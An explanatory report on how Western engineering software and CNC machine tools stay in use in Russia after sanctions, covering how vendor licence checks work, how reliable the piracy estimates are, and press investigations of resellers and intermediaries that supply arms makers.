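# Pirated engineering software in Russia, China and Iran, and what it shows about licence enforcement

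## What is engineering software, and how does its maker control who can run it?

Engineers use engineering software to design, simulate and manufacture physical products, from door hinges to processors. Companies in the United States and Europe make the best-known programs. They sell customers a licence, which is permission to run a program on stated terms, rather than the program itself. The program runs only if a test called a licence check succeeds.

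The licence check matters most when a government or a vendor wants to cut a customer off. United States sanctions and export controls keep vendors from selling to most customers in Iran and many in China. Siemens and other industrial suppliers began winding down their Russian business after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as The Star reported in *Russian industry faces code crisis as critical software pulled*. Engineers in all three countries went on using the programs. Whether a vendor can stop them depends largely on what is on the customer's computers. Developers of closed AI models would face the same problem if customers held the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

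### The programs

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw and model objects. An engineer designing a pump housing, for example, builds it on screen as an exact three-dimensional shape, which a machine tool can later cut from metal. Autodesk (US) makes AutoCAD, PTC (US) makes Creo, Dassault Systèmes (France) makes CATIA and SOLIDWORKS, and Siemens (Germany) makes Solid Edge and NX. Siemens renamed NX as Designcenter NX in January 2025 and as Designcenter in June 2026, so older documents call it NX.

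Simulation software calculates how a design will behave before anyone builds it. For the pump housing, it could calculate where the wall will crack as the pressure rises. Ansys is the best-known company specialising in this software.

Product lifecycle management (PLM) systems, such as Siemens' Teamcenter, store a product's design and production data. In an aircraft factory, a PLM system records which version of a bracket the engineers approved and which aircraft use it.

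Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) tools. A designer describes a circuit, and the tools lay out its transistors and wires and check the layout against the limits of the factory that will make it. The factory supplies those limits in a set of files called a process design kit (PDK). The main EDA vendors are Synopsys and Cadence, both American. Synopsys announced on 17 July 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Ansys, so one company now sells both chip-design and simulation tools (Synopsys, 2025).

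### How vendors control use

The simplest arrangement is a perpetual licence, usually for one version of the program, with a local key stored as a file on the customer's disk. Siemens' *Solid Edge Types of Solid Edge Licenses* (2024) shows such a file, a few lines of plain text that list the features the customer bought and the hardware number of one computer. The sample file has an expiry date, so a local key need not be perpetual. Solid Edge reads the file when it starts and runs if everything matches, without contacting a server. Because the customer's machine holds both the whole program and the key, the vendor can withhold little except new versions, support and replacement keys. SOLIDWORKS sells its perpetual licence with a subscription that provides new releases, technical support and cloud services, and only the subscription can lapse.

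A company with many engineers can instead run a licence server, a computer on its own network that gives out permission to use the software. COMSOL, which makes simulation software, uses a common licence manager called FlexNet. Its *What Is the FlexNet® License Manager?* explains that the licence manager counts how many people have the program open and returns an error once the number exceeds what the company paid for. Any networked computer can be the server, even a laptop. PTC also uses FlexNet, and Synopsys hosts the *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide*, which suggests that chip-design tools work the same way. Solid Edge contacts the server when it starts and again at intervals, so an engineer who loses the connection can no longer use the program.

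The customer owns the licence server, though, and the vendor does not have to be connected to it. The vendor controls the licence file. According to a post on PTC Community, the authorisation string for a PTC floating licence (one that any computer on the network can borrow) is specific to the number of seats and the expiry date. A vendor can refuse to issue the next file, but it cannot switch off the software before the current file expires.

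Online activation requires the software to connect to the vendor's server at least once. According to Autodesk's *Product support lifecycle*, a customer with a perpetual licence for a 2021 or earlier product has to connect only once and can then work offline. The vendor can still stop activating old versions later. According to the same page, Autodesk ended activation support for perpetual licences of its 2017 and earlier versions on 1 July 2026. Copies that customers had already activated still work, but a customer whose computer fails cannot activate the old version on a new one.

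Dassault Systèmes goes further by requiring customers to reactivate every licence each year, including perpetual ones, under its *Offering Specific Terms (OST) for SOLIDWORKS Desktop Release 2026* (2025). Otherwise the program stops until they do. Customers with perpetual licences keep the right to use the program even while it will not start. These terms cover the 2026 release and do not show how copies sold in Russia before 2022 behave.

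A subscription gives the customer permission to run the program for a limited time. Autodesk stopped selling new perpetual licences in January 2016, according to its *Subscription benefits*. Its subscribers sign in under their own names, and the program checks their status when it restarts and once every 24 hours if it stays open. A single user can work offline for up to 30 days before the program stops, according to Autodesk's *User authentication*. A 2021 Autodesk document for the US government also lists plans for machines that stay offline for 365 or 1,095 days. In every case the entire program is still on the customer's disk, and if the vendor cancels the permission, the customer may not be affected for up to a month, or up to three years on the longest plan.

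A vendor can keep a feature's working code from customers only by running the feature on its own servers. The customer's machine sends a request and receives the results, and the vendor can end the service at any moment. Software sold as "cloud" does not always work this way. Siemens describes NX X, the subscription form of its CAD program, as "locally installed, with cloud licensing", meaning that the program is on the customer's computer but permission to run it comes from Siemens. CIMdata, a consultancy, notes that NX X also manages data in the cloud, so a customer who loses the account may lose its own files too. Siemens also sells the program with the same core features under an ordinary floating or machine-locked licence. While it does, the stricter check on NX X gives limited protection, because anyone trying to avoid it can choose the version with the weaker check.

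### Why a check on the customer's machine can fail

Researchers who study software protection use the term man-at-the-end attack for an attack by someone who has the program on their own machine. In *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process*, Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2020) explain that this attacker controls the whole device, can inspect and change both the stored program and the running one, and can turn off security features of the operating system. The program therefore cannot rely on anything around it. A user can defeat a licence check either by altering the program so that it runs whatever the result, or by leaving the program unchanged and forging what it checks, such as the licence file or a server's reply.

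Vendors make licences harder to forge. Ansys' *Explanation of Licensing Terms* describes a key that Ansys computes from the other data in the licence file and the hardware number of the customer's server. If someone edits the number of seats in the file, the key no longer matches. But the code that checks the key runs on the user's computer, where the user can change it. A licence server doesn't solve this, because the user owns the server. A daily call to the vendor doesn't solve it either, because an altered program can skip the call.

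*Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption, described there as common in the field, that protection can only delay such attacks, not prevent them. Defenders can rely only on protections inside the program and on servers they control. Stronger cryptographic methods exist, but according to the 2020 paper they slow a program by orders of magnitude, which is impractical for a simulation that already runs overnight. The practical aim is to make an attack so slow and expensive that it is not worth attempting.

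This aim is sensible against a commercial pirate but weaker against a state-backed user, meaning an organisation that a government owns, funds or protects from legal consequences. Such a user may be unable to buy a licence at any price, so the licence price does not limit how much effort is worth spending on a crack. Each version also needs to be cracked only once, after which others can copy the result. The vendor has to protect every new release afresh, but this also means that cracked versions become outdated.

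Outsiders can't easily tell how well a particular engineering program resists attack. Canavese and colleagues found that most companies selling protection tools forbid customers to publish the results of attacks on those tools, and that these companies do not share their own test reports with academics.

### Five kinds of unlicensed use

Vendors define piracy broadly. Autodesk's *Software piracy* covers hacked programs, keys that people copy or sell, and use on more computers than the licence allows. Dassault Systèmes' *Anti-Piracy and Compliance Program* adds using licences across borders and using demonstration licences for real production. Evidence about Russia, China and Iran mixes at least five situations that have little in common except that the vendor objects to them.

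A cracked copy is one that somebody has altered, or supplied with forged credentials, so that it passes the licence check. The vendor earns nothing from it and cannot switch it off. The vendor may still learn that the copy exists. Dassault Systèmes, for example, says it collects connection data from unauthorised users, though a computer with no internet connection would send none.

Software that still runs after its licence is revoked is a different case, because the customer paid for it. The vendor later ended the contract or left the country, but nothing on the customer's machine changed. Continued use may be lawful. Autodesk tells owners of its perpetual licences that they may use an unsupported version for as long as they like. Whether a terminated contract or a sanctions rule overrides such permission depends on the contract and the country.

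Reuse at several sites also starts with a genuine licence. A corporate group buys seats for one plant and its other plants use them. The SOLIDWORKS terms confine a licence to the country the customer ordered it for, apart from business trips of up to thirty days, so a sister office abroad that uses the licence is infringing.

In a third-country purchase, a company in a country where the vendor still sells buys the licence and passes it on to a user elsewhere. The vendor is paid, and the buyer looks like an ordinary customer. The program is genuine and may come with updates and support. The arrangement breaches the contract and often export law, and the vendor can refuse the next activation once it finds out who the real user is.

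The last kind is a copy stolen from the vendor itself, by breaking into its network or with an employee's help. The thief may get material that customers never receive, such as source code, and then doesn't have to reverse-engineer the finished program to learn how its licence check works.

### What a piracy rate counts

The best-known piracy rates come from BSA, a trade association that speaks for software companies and whose subsidiary carries out licence reviews for Autodesk. The market-research firm IDC does the calculation. BSA's *Methodology* gives the method for 2017, which in essence is a subtraction:

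$$\text{unlicensed rate} = \frac{\text{units installed} - \text{units legally acquired}}{\text{units installed}}$$

IDC estimates the units installed by multiplying the number of PCs that received software during the year by the average number of programs per PC, which it takes from surveys. It estimates the units legally acquired by dividing the value of the software market by an average price. Neither estimate involves checking licences. Canavese and colleagues cite BSA's worldwide estimate that 37% of installed software had no licence.

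The five kinds of unlicensed use would affect such a figure differently. A cracked copy, a stolen copy or a licence reused at a second plant raises the rate, because it adds to the number of copies installed but not to the number acquired. A third-country purchase counts as a sale where the dealer is and as an installation where the engineer is, so it raises the rate in the country of use and lowers it in the dealer's. A revoked licence on an old computer mostly goes uncounted, because IDC counts software that people installed during the year.

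The rate also covers all PC software, from operating systems to games, but not programs that run on servers, where much heavy simulation takes place. It does not measure engineering tools separately, and the data are from 2017, five years before the vendors withdrew from Russia.

Even within its own scope, BSA's piracy estimate depends on the method used. *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics*, a paper by a researcher at the National University of Singapore, compares BSA's national rates for 1997 to 2007. BSA replaced its consultant and revised its method around 2002–03. The average rate fell by 2.0 percentage points a year before the change and by 1.1 afterwards. By 2007 the published average was just over 55%, whereas the earlier trend would have led to about 45%. The break also appears among countries that BSA covered throughout, so the addition of countries with high piracy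 does not explain it. BSA revised its method again in 2011, so the criticism may not fully apply to the 2017 figures.

A survey of engineering firms alone would avoid some of these faults, but it would still need to define which kind of use it counted. Suppose a design bureau runs one CAD program on 100 computers. Twenty copies are cracked, fifty run on perpetual licences that the vendor has since revoked, and thirty use licences that a dealer abroad bought. Counting every copy the vendor doesn't permit would put unlicensed use at 100%, while counting only cracked copies would put it at 20%. To stop the bureau, the vendor would need to know the breakdown, because yearly reactivation could have stopped the fifty copies with revoked licences and closer scrutiny of dealers might have caught the thirty with licences bought abroad, but neither measure would affect the twenty cracked copies.

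## How much of Russia's engineering software has been unlicensed since the vendors left?

Published estimates of unlicensed software in Russia don't separate cracked copies from revoked licences or purchases abroad. The most specific estimate is 70% for 2024, and it covers only engineering software. It comes from Andrei Seravkin, who runs Nanosoft, a Russian company that sells a rival to AutoCAD. He counted customers who had once paid for their licences. More than half of the copies in use plausibly lack the vendor's permission, but it is unknown how many of those are cracked.

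### Before the vendors left

Unlicensed software was common in Russia long before the sanctions. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Global software piracy* gives a rate of 83% for 2005. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) gives 63% for 2011, 62% for 2013, 64% for 2015 and 62% for 2017, when China's rate was 66%. Part of the fall from 83% may be due to BSA's change of method in 2011 rather than a change in what Russian users did.

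bne IntelliNews' *Use of pirated software in Russia lowest since 2013* (2018) reported the 2017 figure as illegal software on 62% of all devices. This is a misreading, because BSA's rate is a share of programs, not of computers. Analysts surveyed by the newspaper Vedomosti credited the two-point fall since 2015 to subscriptions and to companies' growing interest in information security, but two points is a small change for such an indirect estimate.

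BSA's estimate of the commercial value of unlicensed software in Russia fell much further, from $3.2 billion in 2011 to $1.3 billion in 2017. It halved between 2013 and 2015, when the rouble collapsed, and BSA warns that exchange rates affect its dollar figures.

Because BSA didn't measure engineering tools separately, none of these rates gives a starting point for them.

### From withdrawal to ban

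Autodesk announced in March 2022 that it was suspending its Russian business immediately, TASS reported. In *AutoCAD всё*, an article on the Russian industry news site www1.ru, design engineer Alexey Ivanov said that many construction companies kept using AutoCAD although Autodesk had revoked their licences. According to Leave Russia, which tracks foreign companies' exits, Autodesk liquidated its Russian entity in October 2023 but still supported use of its software until a ban that would start on 20 March 2024. These accounts differ, but both could be true of different customers, since subscriptions expire and old perpetual licences don't.

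The European Union acted in between. Its twelfth package of sanctions prohibited companies from supplying two kinds of software to the Russian government or to organisations established in Russia from 18 December 2023. The European Commission's *Software* (2024), a set of questions and answers about the ban, lists them. One is software for managing enterprises, which includes PLM. The other is software for design and manufacture:

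- CAD
- computer-aided manufacturing (CAM), which turns a design into instructions for machine tools
- building information modelling (BIM), which represents a building as a three-dimensional model with data attached to each part
- engineer-to-order software, for products that a company designs for each customer

The list doesn't name simulation software or EDA tools, but it covers "typical components" of the listed suites, which might include some of them. The ban also covers updates and technical assistance. Suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to wind down existing contracts.

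The EU's ban applies to suppliers and doesn't stop a program that is already running. The Commission says the aim is to deprive Russian users of the latest software development, which is realistic given how licence checks work. www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Domestic Programs to Replace Sanctioned Software for Large-Scale Production* claimed that even licences Russian enterprises had already paid for would stop working. That would be true only of licences that had to contact the vendor.

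The Commission also lets an EU supplier keep providing software to a multinational client with Russian affiliates. The exception does not apply if the client may really be buying for a Russian subsidiary, and the supplier must check for this.

In early 2024 Autodesk wrote to its customers that they "must not allow" Russian subsidiaries, third parties based in Russia or Russian legal entities to use its products and services, according to the passage www1.ru quoted. This wording suits a foreign group with a Russian branch better than a purely Russian firm, though www1.ru describes the recipients as Russian clients and Seravkin says Autodesk wrote to all of them. Although Autodesk is American, www1.ru links the letter to the EU package, and Autodesk's ban began on the day the EU's wind-down period ended.

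The United States followed in June 2024, when the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued its *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*. The determination took effect on 12 September 2024 and prohibits Americans from providing IT support or cloud services for design and manufacturing software to anyone in Russia. It exempts Russian entities that Americans own or control, and software that the Commerce Department has authorised. The Commerce Department issued its own restrictions at the same time, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the joint measures also cover Belarus.

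Autodesk could still cut off Russian users who depended on its servers. Ivanov expected no consequences from its letter because the company "has no leverage" over Russian builders, but this was true only of copies that never contact Autodesk. www1.ru's *Болт с резьбой на хитрую гайку* (2024) reported that Russian developers had kept using Autodesk's cloud service BIM 360, either by hiding their location with VPNs or by using licences from Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, until Autodesk began blocking their accounts in July 2024.

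### The estimate of 65% to 70%

In *Thousands of engineers cannot be transferred to another product* (2025), an Interfax interview republished by the developers' association Russoft, Seravkin said that piracy in the engineering software market rose from 65% in 2023 to 70% in 2024, "according to our estimates". He attributed the rise to Western vendors' licences becoming invalid, some in 2023 and others in 2024, which made de facto "pirates" of customers who had paid for the programs and kept using them.

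He didn't explain the method, or say whether the percentages refer to seats, companies or money. Nanosoft was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a large number of engineers without valid software licences appeals to investors in a company that hopes to sell them licences.

The size of the increase is odd as well. Autodesk's products made up about 90% of software in construction design, according to Renat Lashin, head of an association of Russian software producers. Mikhail Bocharov of the Russian developer CSoft Development put the share in mechanical engineering at about 50%. Seravkin says that construction accounts for twice as many licences as mechanical engineering. Taken together, these figures give Autodesk roughly three quarters of the market:

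$$\frac{2 \times 90\% + 1 \times 50\%}{3} \approx 77\%$$

If 65 of every 100 seats were unlicensed in 2023 and Autodesk had 77% of the other 35, its letter would have made about 27 more seats unlicensed, raising the rate to 92%, not 70%. The rate could still have been 70% if 22 of those 27 seats had moved to paid Russian programs within the year. But that would have nearly quadrupled the number of paid seats outside Autodesk, from 8 to 30, and Seravkin says that the market grew by only 16–18% in 2024 and that companies can't move thousands of engineers quickly.

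More likely, the market shares include pirated copies, or the 65% already includes many customers whose licences had lapsed by 2023. In the second case, the 2024 increase would reflect only the last part of the vendors' withdrawal's effect. Either way, the five-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the letter.

Seravkin's category also becomes harder to interpret over time. Under Autodesk's licence terms, a customer who paid until 2022 and was still running an unaltered copy in 2025 probably had an old perpetual licence or had renewed through another country. Others would have had to stop using the software or find a cracked copy, so some of the customers he describes as having paid may now be pirates in the usual sense.

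### How revoking licences raises the piracy rate

In a hypothetical market of 100 seats at the end of 2023, 65 run cracked Western programs, 15 run Western programs under valid licences and 20 run purchased Russian programs. The piracy rate is 65%. The Western vendors then revoke their 15 licences. If everyone keeps working as before, the rate rises to 80% the next day, although nobody has cracked or installed anything new.

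Now suppose that some users switch during 2024. Seven people with cracked copies and three with revoked licences buy Russian programs.

| Seats | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked Western programs | 65 | 58 |
| Western programs with a valid licence | 15 | 0 |
| Western programs with a revoked licence | 0 | 12 |
| Russian programs, paid for | 20 | 30 |
| **Piracy rate** | **65%** | **70%** |

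The piracy rate rises by five points, the same increase Seravkin reported, even though the number of cracked copies falls and the number of seats of Russian software grows by half. The rate can therefore rise while users are giving up cracked software.

The same market can produce very different figures for Russian software. All ten licences sold in 2024 were Russian, so Russian companies had 100% of sales, while their programs ran on 30% of seats. If the seats are split equally among ten firms, and nine of them have three or four Russian seats each, then 90% of firms use Russian software. Figures of 70% piracy, 100% Russian sales and 90% Russian adoption could therefore all be true for the same year.

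### Over 80% of sales, 84.8% of companies

The published figures differ in the same way. Korus Consulting's *Как инженерный отечественный софт вышел на траекторию роста* (2025) quotes Sergei Sych, a product director at a Nanosoft subsidiary, who cited unnamed experts as saying that Russian products make up more than 80% of the supply of engineering software by market volume. The article appeared on 2 May, three days before Russoft posted the interview with Seravkin, so Nanosoft was publicising a high piracy rate and a high Russian market share at about the same time.

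Both can be true, because a cracked or revoked copy brings in no money and so doesn't appear in sales. Russian vendors' share of sales would have risen after 2022 even if no engineer had changed programs, because the largest foreign vendors had stopped selling. Total sales are a better sign of whether users switched. The consultancy Strategy Partners valued the market at 27 billion roubles in 2023, and Sych put its current size at 32 billion, which fits the growth of 16–18% that Seravkin described. Nanosoft's revenue rose by 16%. If a large share of Autodesk's former users had bought replacements in the year of the ban, sales would probably have grown faster, particularly as rouble figures include price rises.

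A survey by CSoft Development and the Moscow Power Engineering Institute (MEI), a university, found that 84.8% of Russian industrial enterprises use domestic software, according to www1.ru's *Отечественный софт на марше*. Domestic programs make up more than 75% of the software they use only in some cases, so a company counts even if it has one Russian program among many Western ones. The article doesn't give the sample size or explain how the researchers chose the companies.

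The results by product suggest that the sample was not typical of industry. Of the companies surveyed, 63.3% used Nanosoft's nanoCAD and 34% used CSoft's Model Studio CS, a BIM program. Ascon's KOMPAS-3D was used by 27.4%, and Top Systems' T-FLEX by only 5.1%. But Seravkin says that Ascon and Top Systems were the two major Russian vendors left in mechanical engineering after the Western ones withdrew, and that Nanosoft joined them only in 2024. A representative sample of manufacturers should have contained more Ascon and Top Systems users. The survey may have included too many construction companies or too many customers of the company that ran it.

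CSoft's owners are also Nanosoft's main shareholders, as Interfax pointed out to Seravkin. The 70%, 80% and 84.8% figures all come from people at these two companies, so their agreement adds little evidence. Nothing suggests that these people invented the numbers, but no outsider has shown how to reproduce them.

Companies that buy a Russian licence may also keep working in a foreign program. Seravkin expects customers to switch "de jure" within a few years but calls it an open question whether they will switch de facto. He says state-owned companies and their closest contractors make up more than half of the market. Anna Nikitchenko of the consultancy O2Consulting told Korus Consulting that mandatory replacement of foreign software in state bodies and critical infrastructure drove most of the change. Private companies that felt no such pressure, she said, preferred to "freeze" their foreign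 programs, which already worked and had cost them a great deal, by running them without updates.

The pressure to keep a Western program also varies with its type. In its coverage of the EU ban, www1.ru reported that Russian products could fully replace foreign CAD, but only 40–70% of simulation software and less than 40% of PLM. The CAD claim is generous because it averages across drawing, modelling and preparing documents. Nikitchenko also said Russian developers lag furthest in simulation. Evgeny Smirnov of the software company Navicon said that some specialised programs, such as those for mine surveyors, have no replacement. Foreign software use is probably much higher among engineers who simulate than among those who draw, which a single rate for all engineering software would not show.

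### Later figures and Revenera's ranking

More recent estimates give some idea of how far Russian software had replaced foreign software by 2025, but none updates Seravkin's 70%. In October 2025, CSoft Development, which sells Russian BIM software, put the Russian share at 51% in BIM and 74% in enterprise resource planning, the software companies use for finance and logistics, according to www1.ru (2025). By that estimate, almost half of BIM software, one of the fields Autodesk dominated, was still foreign more than a year after the ban.

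Naumen, a Russian software developer, surveyed companies at the end of 2025 and found that over 70% still used foreign corporate software, according to dev.ua's *Import substitution failed*. As reasons, 32% of respondents said they saw no domestic equivalent and 16% said Russian products were too expensive. The similarity to Seravkin's 70% is a coincidence, because Naumen asked about corporate software in sectors from banking to transport and counted any company using even one foreign program, whether or not its licence was valid.

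HSE University's *Цифровая трансформация машиностроения* (2026) has the largest sample of known size, with more than 1,700 machine-building organisations surveyed in 2025. About 55% of them used digital design and modelling systems, and 30% used them widely. The researchers didn't ask whose programs these were or whether anyone had paid for them. But if Seravkin's claim means that 70% of all companies pirate design software, it can't be true of machine-building, where only about 55% use it.

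Revenera, an American company, sells Compliance Intelligence, which vendors build into their software to detect and report unlicensed use. Revenera's *Software Piracy Statistics* ranked China first, Russia second and Iran seventh for unlicensed use as of September 2024. In a November 2025 press release, Revenera (2025) said that China and Russia still had the highest levels. The release also mentions a survey of 501 product leaders, but the ranking comes from the detection data.

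Revenera profits when vendors worry about piracy, but its method does count real machines. Revenera said in an earlier edition that it ranked countries by the number of unique machines running unpaid software, so large countries can rank high even if their rate of unlicensed use is low. This is how the United States could come third in 2024 although BSA puts the unlicensed rate in North America at 16%. The data also cover all kinds of software that Revenera's customers sell, with no separate figure for Russian engineers.

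The ranking can't show whether the vendors' withdrawal made a difference, because Russia was already second in 2014 and again in Revenera's *Software Piracy Statistics 2021* (2021), a year before the invasion. Revenera's definition of piracy also differs from Seravkin's. Its *Software Piracy and Compliance 2025 Outlook* defines piracy as tampering with software to remove or bypass its licence check, and separates this from exceeding or stretching the terms of a licence. By that definition, a former customer who runs an unaltered copy on a revoked licence wouldn't count as a pirate.

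This kind of detection also works only if the copy can send its report over the internet. Seravkin says that many medium and large Russian customers have restricted designers' internet access and moved them to a separate part of the company network, partly because they feared losing data to Western vendors. Revenera's tools would miss unlicensed copies on those machines, and these companies are among the country's largest users of engineering software.

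## How do Russian arms plants keep Western design software running?

Most of the public evidence on Western design software in Russian arms plants comes from one investigation, which the independent Russian outlet IStories published on 13 June 2024. A reporter posed as a customer and asked Russian suppliers how a factory could still get Western programs and machine tools. IStories also examined Russian customs records and the suppliers' financial documents, which identify their customers.

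The documents are good evidence that arms makers were paying a supplier. How the software keeps running is less certain, because that account comes from unnamed employees who thought they were talking to a buyer and had a reason to promise that everything worked. Admissions that could get them into trouble deserve more trust, because they had much less reason to invent those. The article reports no purchase, so nobody tested the offers.

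### Siemens licences left over from before the withdrawal

The reporter asked about PLM systems, a market that Siemens, PTC and Dassault Systèmes dominate in Russia, according to IStories. An employee of PLM Ural, a long-standing Siemens supplier in Yekaterinburg, said the company still had perpetual licences to sell. The software couldn't receive the latest updates, and he thought the versions dated from 2021 or 2022. He said they would work for another 10 to 15 years and that PLM Ural's own specialists would fix any problems. He said Siemens couldn't disable the software because it had no access to it, and that many defence enterprises had closed systems of this kind.

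The claim that Siemens cannot switch the software off is credible for a perpetual licence with a local key, and a Russian PLM specialist confirmed this to IStories. The claim that the software will last 10 to 15 years, until between 2034 and 2039, is more doubtful because a plant will probably replace its servers in that time. If the PLM licence is tied to one computer, as a Solid Edge licence file is, the plant would then need a new file from Siemens or a way to make the new server look like the old one. The old version may also fail to run on a newer operating system.

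If licences are tied to computers, somebody would have to match each leftover licence to its buyer's computer, and the article doesn't explain who could do this without Siemens. PLM Ural told IStories that it had stopped selling licensed Siemens PLM software in 2022. That contradicts its employee's account, unless the pool of leftover licences existed and nobody had bought from it since. IStories doesn't name any arms plants among PLM Ural's customers.

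Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions* repeats the claim that some Russian companies retain perpetual licences for Western software, but it relies on the same IStories article and so isn't independent confirmation.

The PLM specialist also said that distributors can unlawfully reuse one licence at several factories if the factories' manufacturing processes are unconnected. Another specialist confirmed that this was possible, though the article gives no example of a plant that did it. The condition makes sense if each plant runs its own licence server, because each server could issue the full number of seats without detecting the other. But if the licence is tied to one computer, the second plant would again have to get past the hardware check.

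### Dassault software sold as a service

When the reporter contacted the Moscow office still listed on Dassault's website, the office referred them to IGA Technologies, a Russian IT company. An employee there recommended 3DEXPERIENCE, Dassault's product lifecycle management system. He said a partner in the Netherlands could get access to the software "because we are an official partner of Dassault". On paper, the customer would buy a service. He explained that because the software was pirated, IGA didn't sell it.

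He called this a well-established practice and said that more than ten clients were using the system. IGA started doing this after sanctions caused trouble with licence keys. Some customers had paid before the sanctions and never received their keys. They are a little like the customers with revoked licences whom Andrei Seravkin counted in his estimate of 65% to 70% piracy, except that they couldn't keep using an existing copy and needed somebody to supply a working one.

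IStories identified the Dutch partner as Slik Solutions, which was formerly also called IGA Technologies. According to a 2022 disclosure, its main owner was the Russian company Implementa. IGA Technologies owns a third of Implementa, so the partner was closely tied to the Russian seller. If Slik Solutions supplied the system to Russian customers after the EU's ban on PLM software took effect, it probably broke the ban even if the invoice described a service, because the ban also covers technical assistance.

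It is unclear whether anyone cracked the software. The Dutch partner could have passed on genuine keys, or IGA could have supplied an altered copy, and a salesman might call either one "pirated".

The employee also claimed that Western technical support still answered questions, but that few customers needed it because the system ran reliably on their servers. Neither Dassault nor IGA replied to IStories.

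### PTC's reseller and the customers in the accounts

An employee of Productive Technological Systems (PTS), which sells PTC's PLM software in Russia, said that PTS looked after its customers' systems itself. If its engineers couldn't solve a serious problem, PTS would contact PTC's technical support, which it could still reach. This route keeps an installed system working but doesn't by itself supply a licence. It depends on PTC's support staff either not knowing or not asking where the fault occurred. Neither PTC nor PTS responded.

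The financial documents name customers of both companies that make weapons or work on them. IGA's customers in 2023 included:

- the Dukhov All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Automatics, which works on nuclear munitions
- the Raduga design bureau, which develops missiles
- the Rubin design bureau, which designs submarines
- the Mayak plant in Kirov, which makes anti-aircraft missiles

PTS's customers also included the Dukhov institute; Avionika, which works on missiles and bombs; and the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, which works on munitions.

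Raduga's payment to IGA could have been for the pirated system, for maintenance of one it had installed legally before 2022, or for unrelated work. The IGA employee didn't name the ten or more clients who used the service. The Dukhov institute paid both resellers, so it may have been running products from two Western vendors, but the accounts don't prove it.

### Machine tools that need the maker's key

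Once engineers have designed a part, a computer numerical control (CNC) machine tool can cut it automatically from programmed instructions. *War Machine* (2024), a report by C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the control unit as a computer that turns those instructions into electrical signals for the motors. The unit's maker owns its software. Sergey Dunaev, chief information officer of the steelmaker Severstal, said in the interview reported by The Star that many makers don't give customers access to the code that runs their plants.

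Some machines also won't run without an activation key, which the manufacturer issues after delivery. Kamil Galeev, who founded the research group Rhodus, says in IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) that makers often withhold the key so that the buyer must contact them after installation. In principle this is a stronger check than a licence file on a customer's disk, because the maker can still refuse to activate the machine after it has arrived.

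The IStories reporter asked Dalkos, a Russian company that advertised imported machinery, how it got round this. An employee described "fictitious sales" to a company in a neighbouring country. Dalkos sends the maker documents for such a sale. If the maker checks these and believes them, it sends the machine's specifications, including whether the machine has a GPS tracker. If there is no tracker, the company in the neighbouring country buys the machine with its keys, and Dalkos imports it into Russia and activates it at the customer's plant.

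The intermediary has to keep posing as the machine's owner after the sale. If the machine's computer fails, the Russian plant tells Dalkos, Dalkos tells the intermediary, and the intermediary asks the maker for help. The employee warned that a plant should never call the maker itself, because that would expose the intermediary.

The deal usually fell through if the machine had a tracker, because the maker would see it move to Russia and refuse to activate it. But the employee said some very rich clients had found technicians who could disable trackers. IStories also found a machine-modernisation company that promised to disable them for 500,000 to 1 million roubles ($5,600 to $11,200).

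The claims about Dalkos are better documented than those about the software resellers. Customs records for 2023 show that Dalkos received goods worth 188 million roubles, including components from the German machine maker Trumpf, through SPE, an Estonian company that belongs to Dalkos's co-owners. A company in the United Arab Emirates was also a party to the deal. The employee put Dalkos's imports that year at 4.5 billion roubles, which is close to the company's registered revenue of about 4.4 billion. The Estonian shipments would account for only about 4% of those imports. Dalkos's customers in 2023 included Uralvagonzavod, which makes tanks, the Obukhov plant, which makes air defence systems, and the Dubna Machine-Building Plant, which makes drones.

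Trumpf replied that it complied with sanctions, had left Russia in April 2024 and couldn't control what its buyers resold. It said it hadn't supplied SPE directly since 2018. Dalkos didn't reply.

Galeev believes that makers usually know where their machines go and sometimes organise the deliveries themselves. The evidence from individual sales is mixed. Vanto Machines, a Spanish dealer, showed IStories the papers for a used machine bound for Istanbul, but customs data recorded a machine of the same make from a Spanish dealer entering Russia. Customs data can also mislead. Customs records listed the transport company Autologistika as the importer of almost a billion roubles' worth of machines, but an employee told an undercover reporter that it didn't trade in machinery.

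The route through third countries was still in use after 2024. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering Central Europe, tried to have a machine tool from a factory in Pleszew, Poland, brought to Russia through a Turkish intermediary, and reported in April 2026 that evading the sanctions was simple. In the same investigation, Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) used customs data to trace at least $1.2 million of the factory's equipment to Russia between the invasion and 30 November 2024.

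### Siemens and Fanuc controllers inside Chinese machines

A Russian buyer doesn't have to deceive a Western maker if the machine is Chinese and only its control system is Western. *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (Steblivskyi and Liemienov, 2026) traces this trade with documents from the Ukrainian armed forces' Cyber Force. Siemens or the Japanese company Fanuc legally sells a control system to a Chinese machine builder, which fits it into its own machine. The machine then counts as Chinese, and China hasn't joined the sanctions.

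Promoil, a Russian distributor that the United States sanctioned in 2023, sold such machines under the brands SOLEX and STANZA. The two analysts compared videos from its customers' workshops with manufacturers' photographs and concluded that the machines came from the Chinese companies Neway and Taikan and the Taiwanese company Akira Seiki. On some machines, a sheet of paper covered the original logo. Nearly every machine in Promoil's February 2025 catalogue had a Fanuc or Siemens controller.

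The videos mostly show suppliers to the arms industry, including a maker of truck components, rather than missile or tank factories. Other documents link the trade more closely to arms production. Promyshlennye Tekhnologii, which builds equipment for Russia's Defence Ministry and its cosmodromes, imported a machine worth 3.39 million yuan from Xi'an, according to a customs declaration from January 2025. The company reportedly ordered machines with Siemens controllers. In August 2025 another supplier, Pumori-Engineering Invest, warned the already sanctioned Arzamas Machine-Building Plant that shipping papers might give false machine names to mislead export-control authorities.

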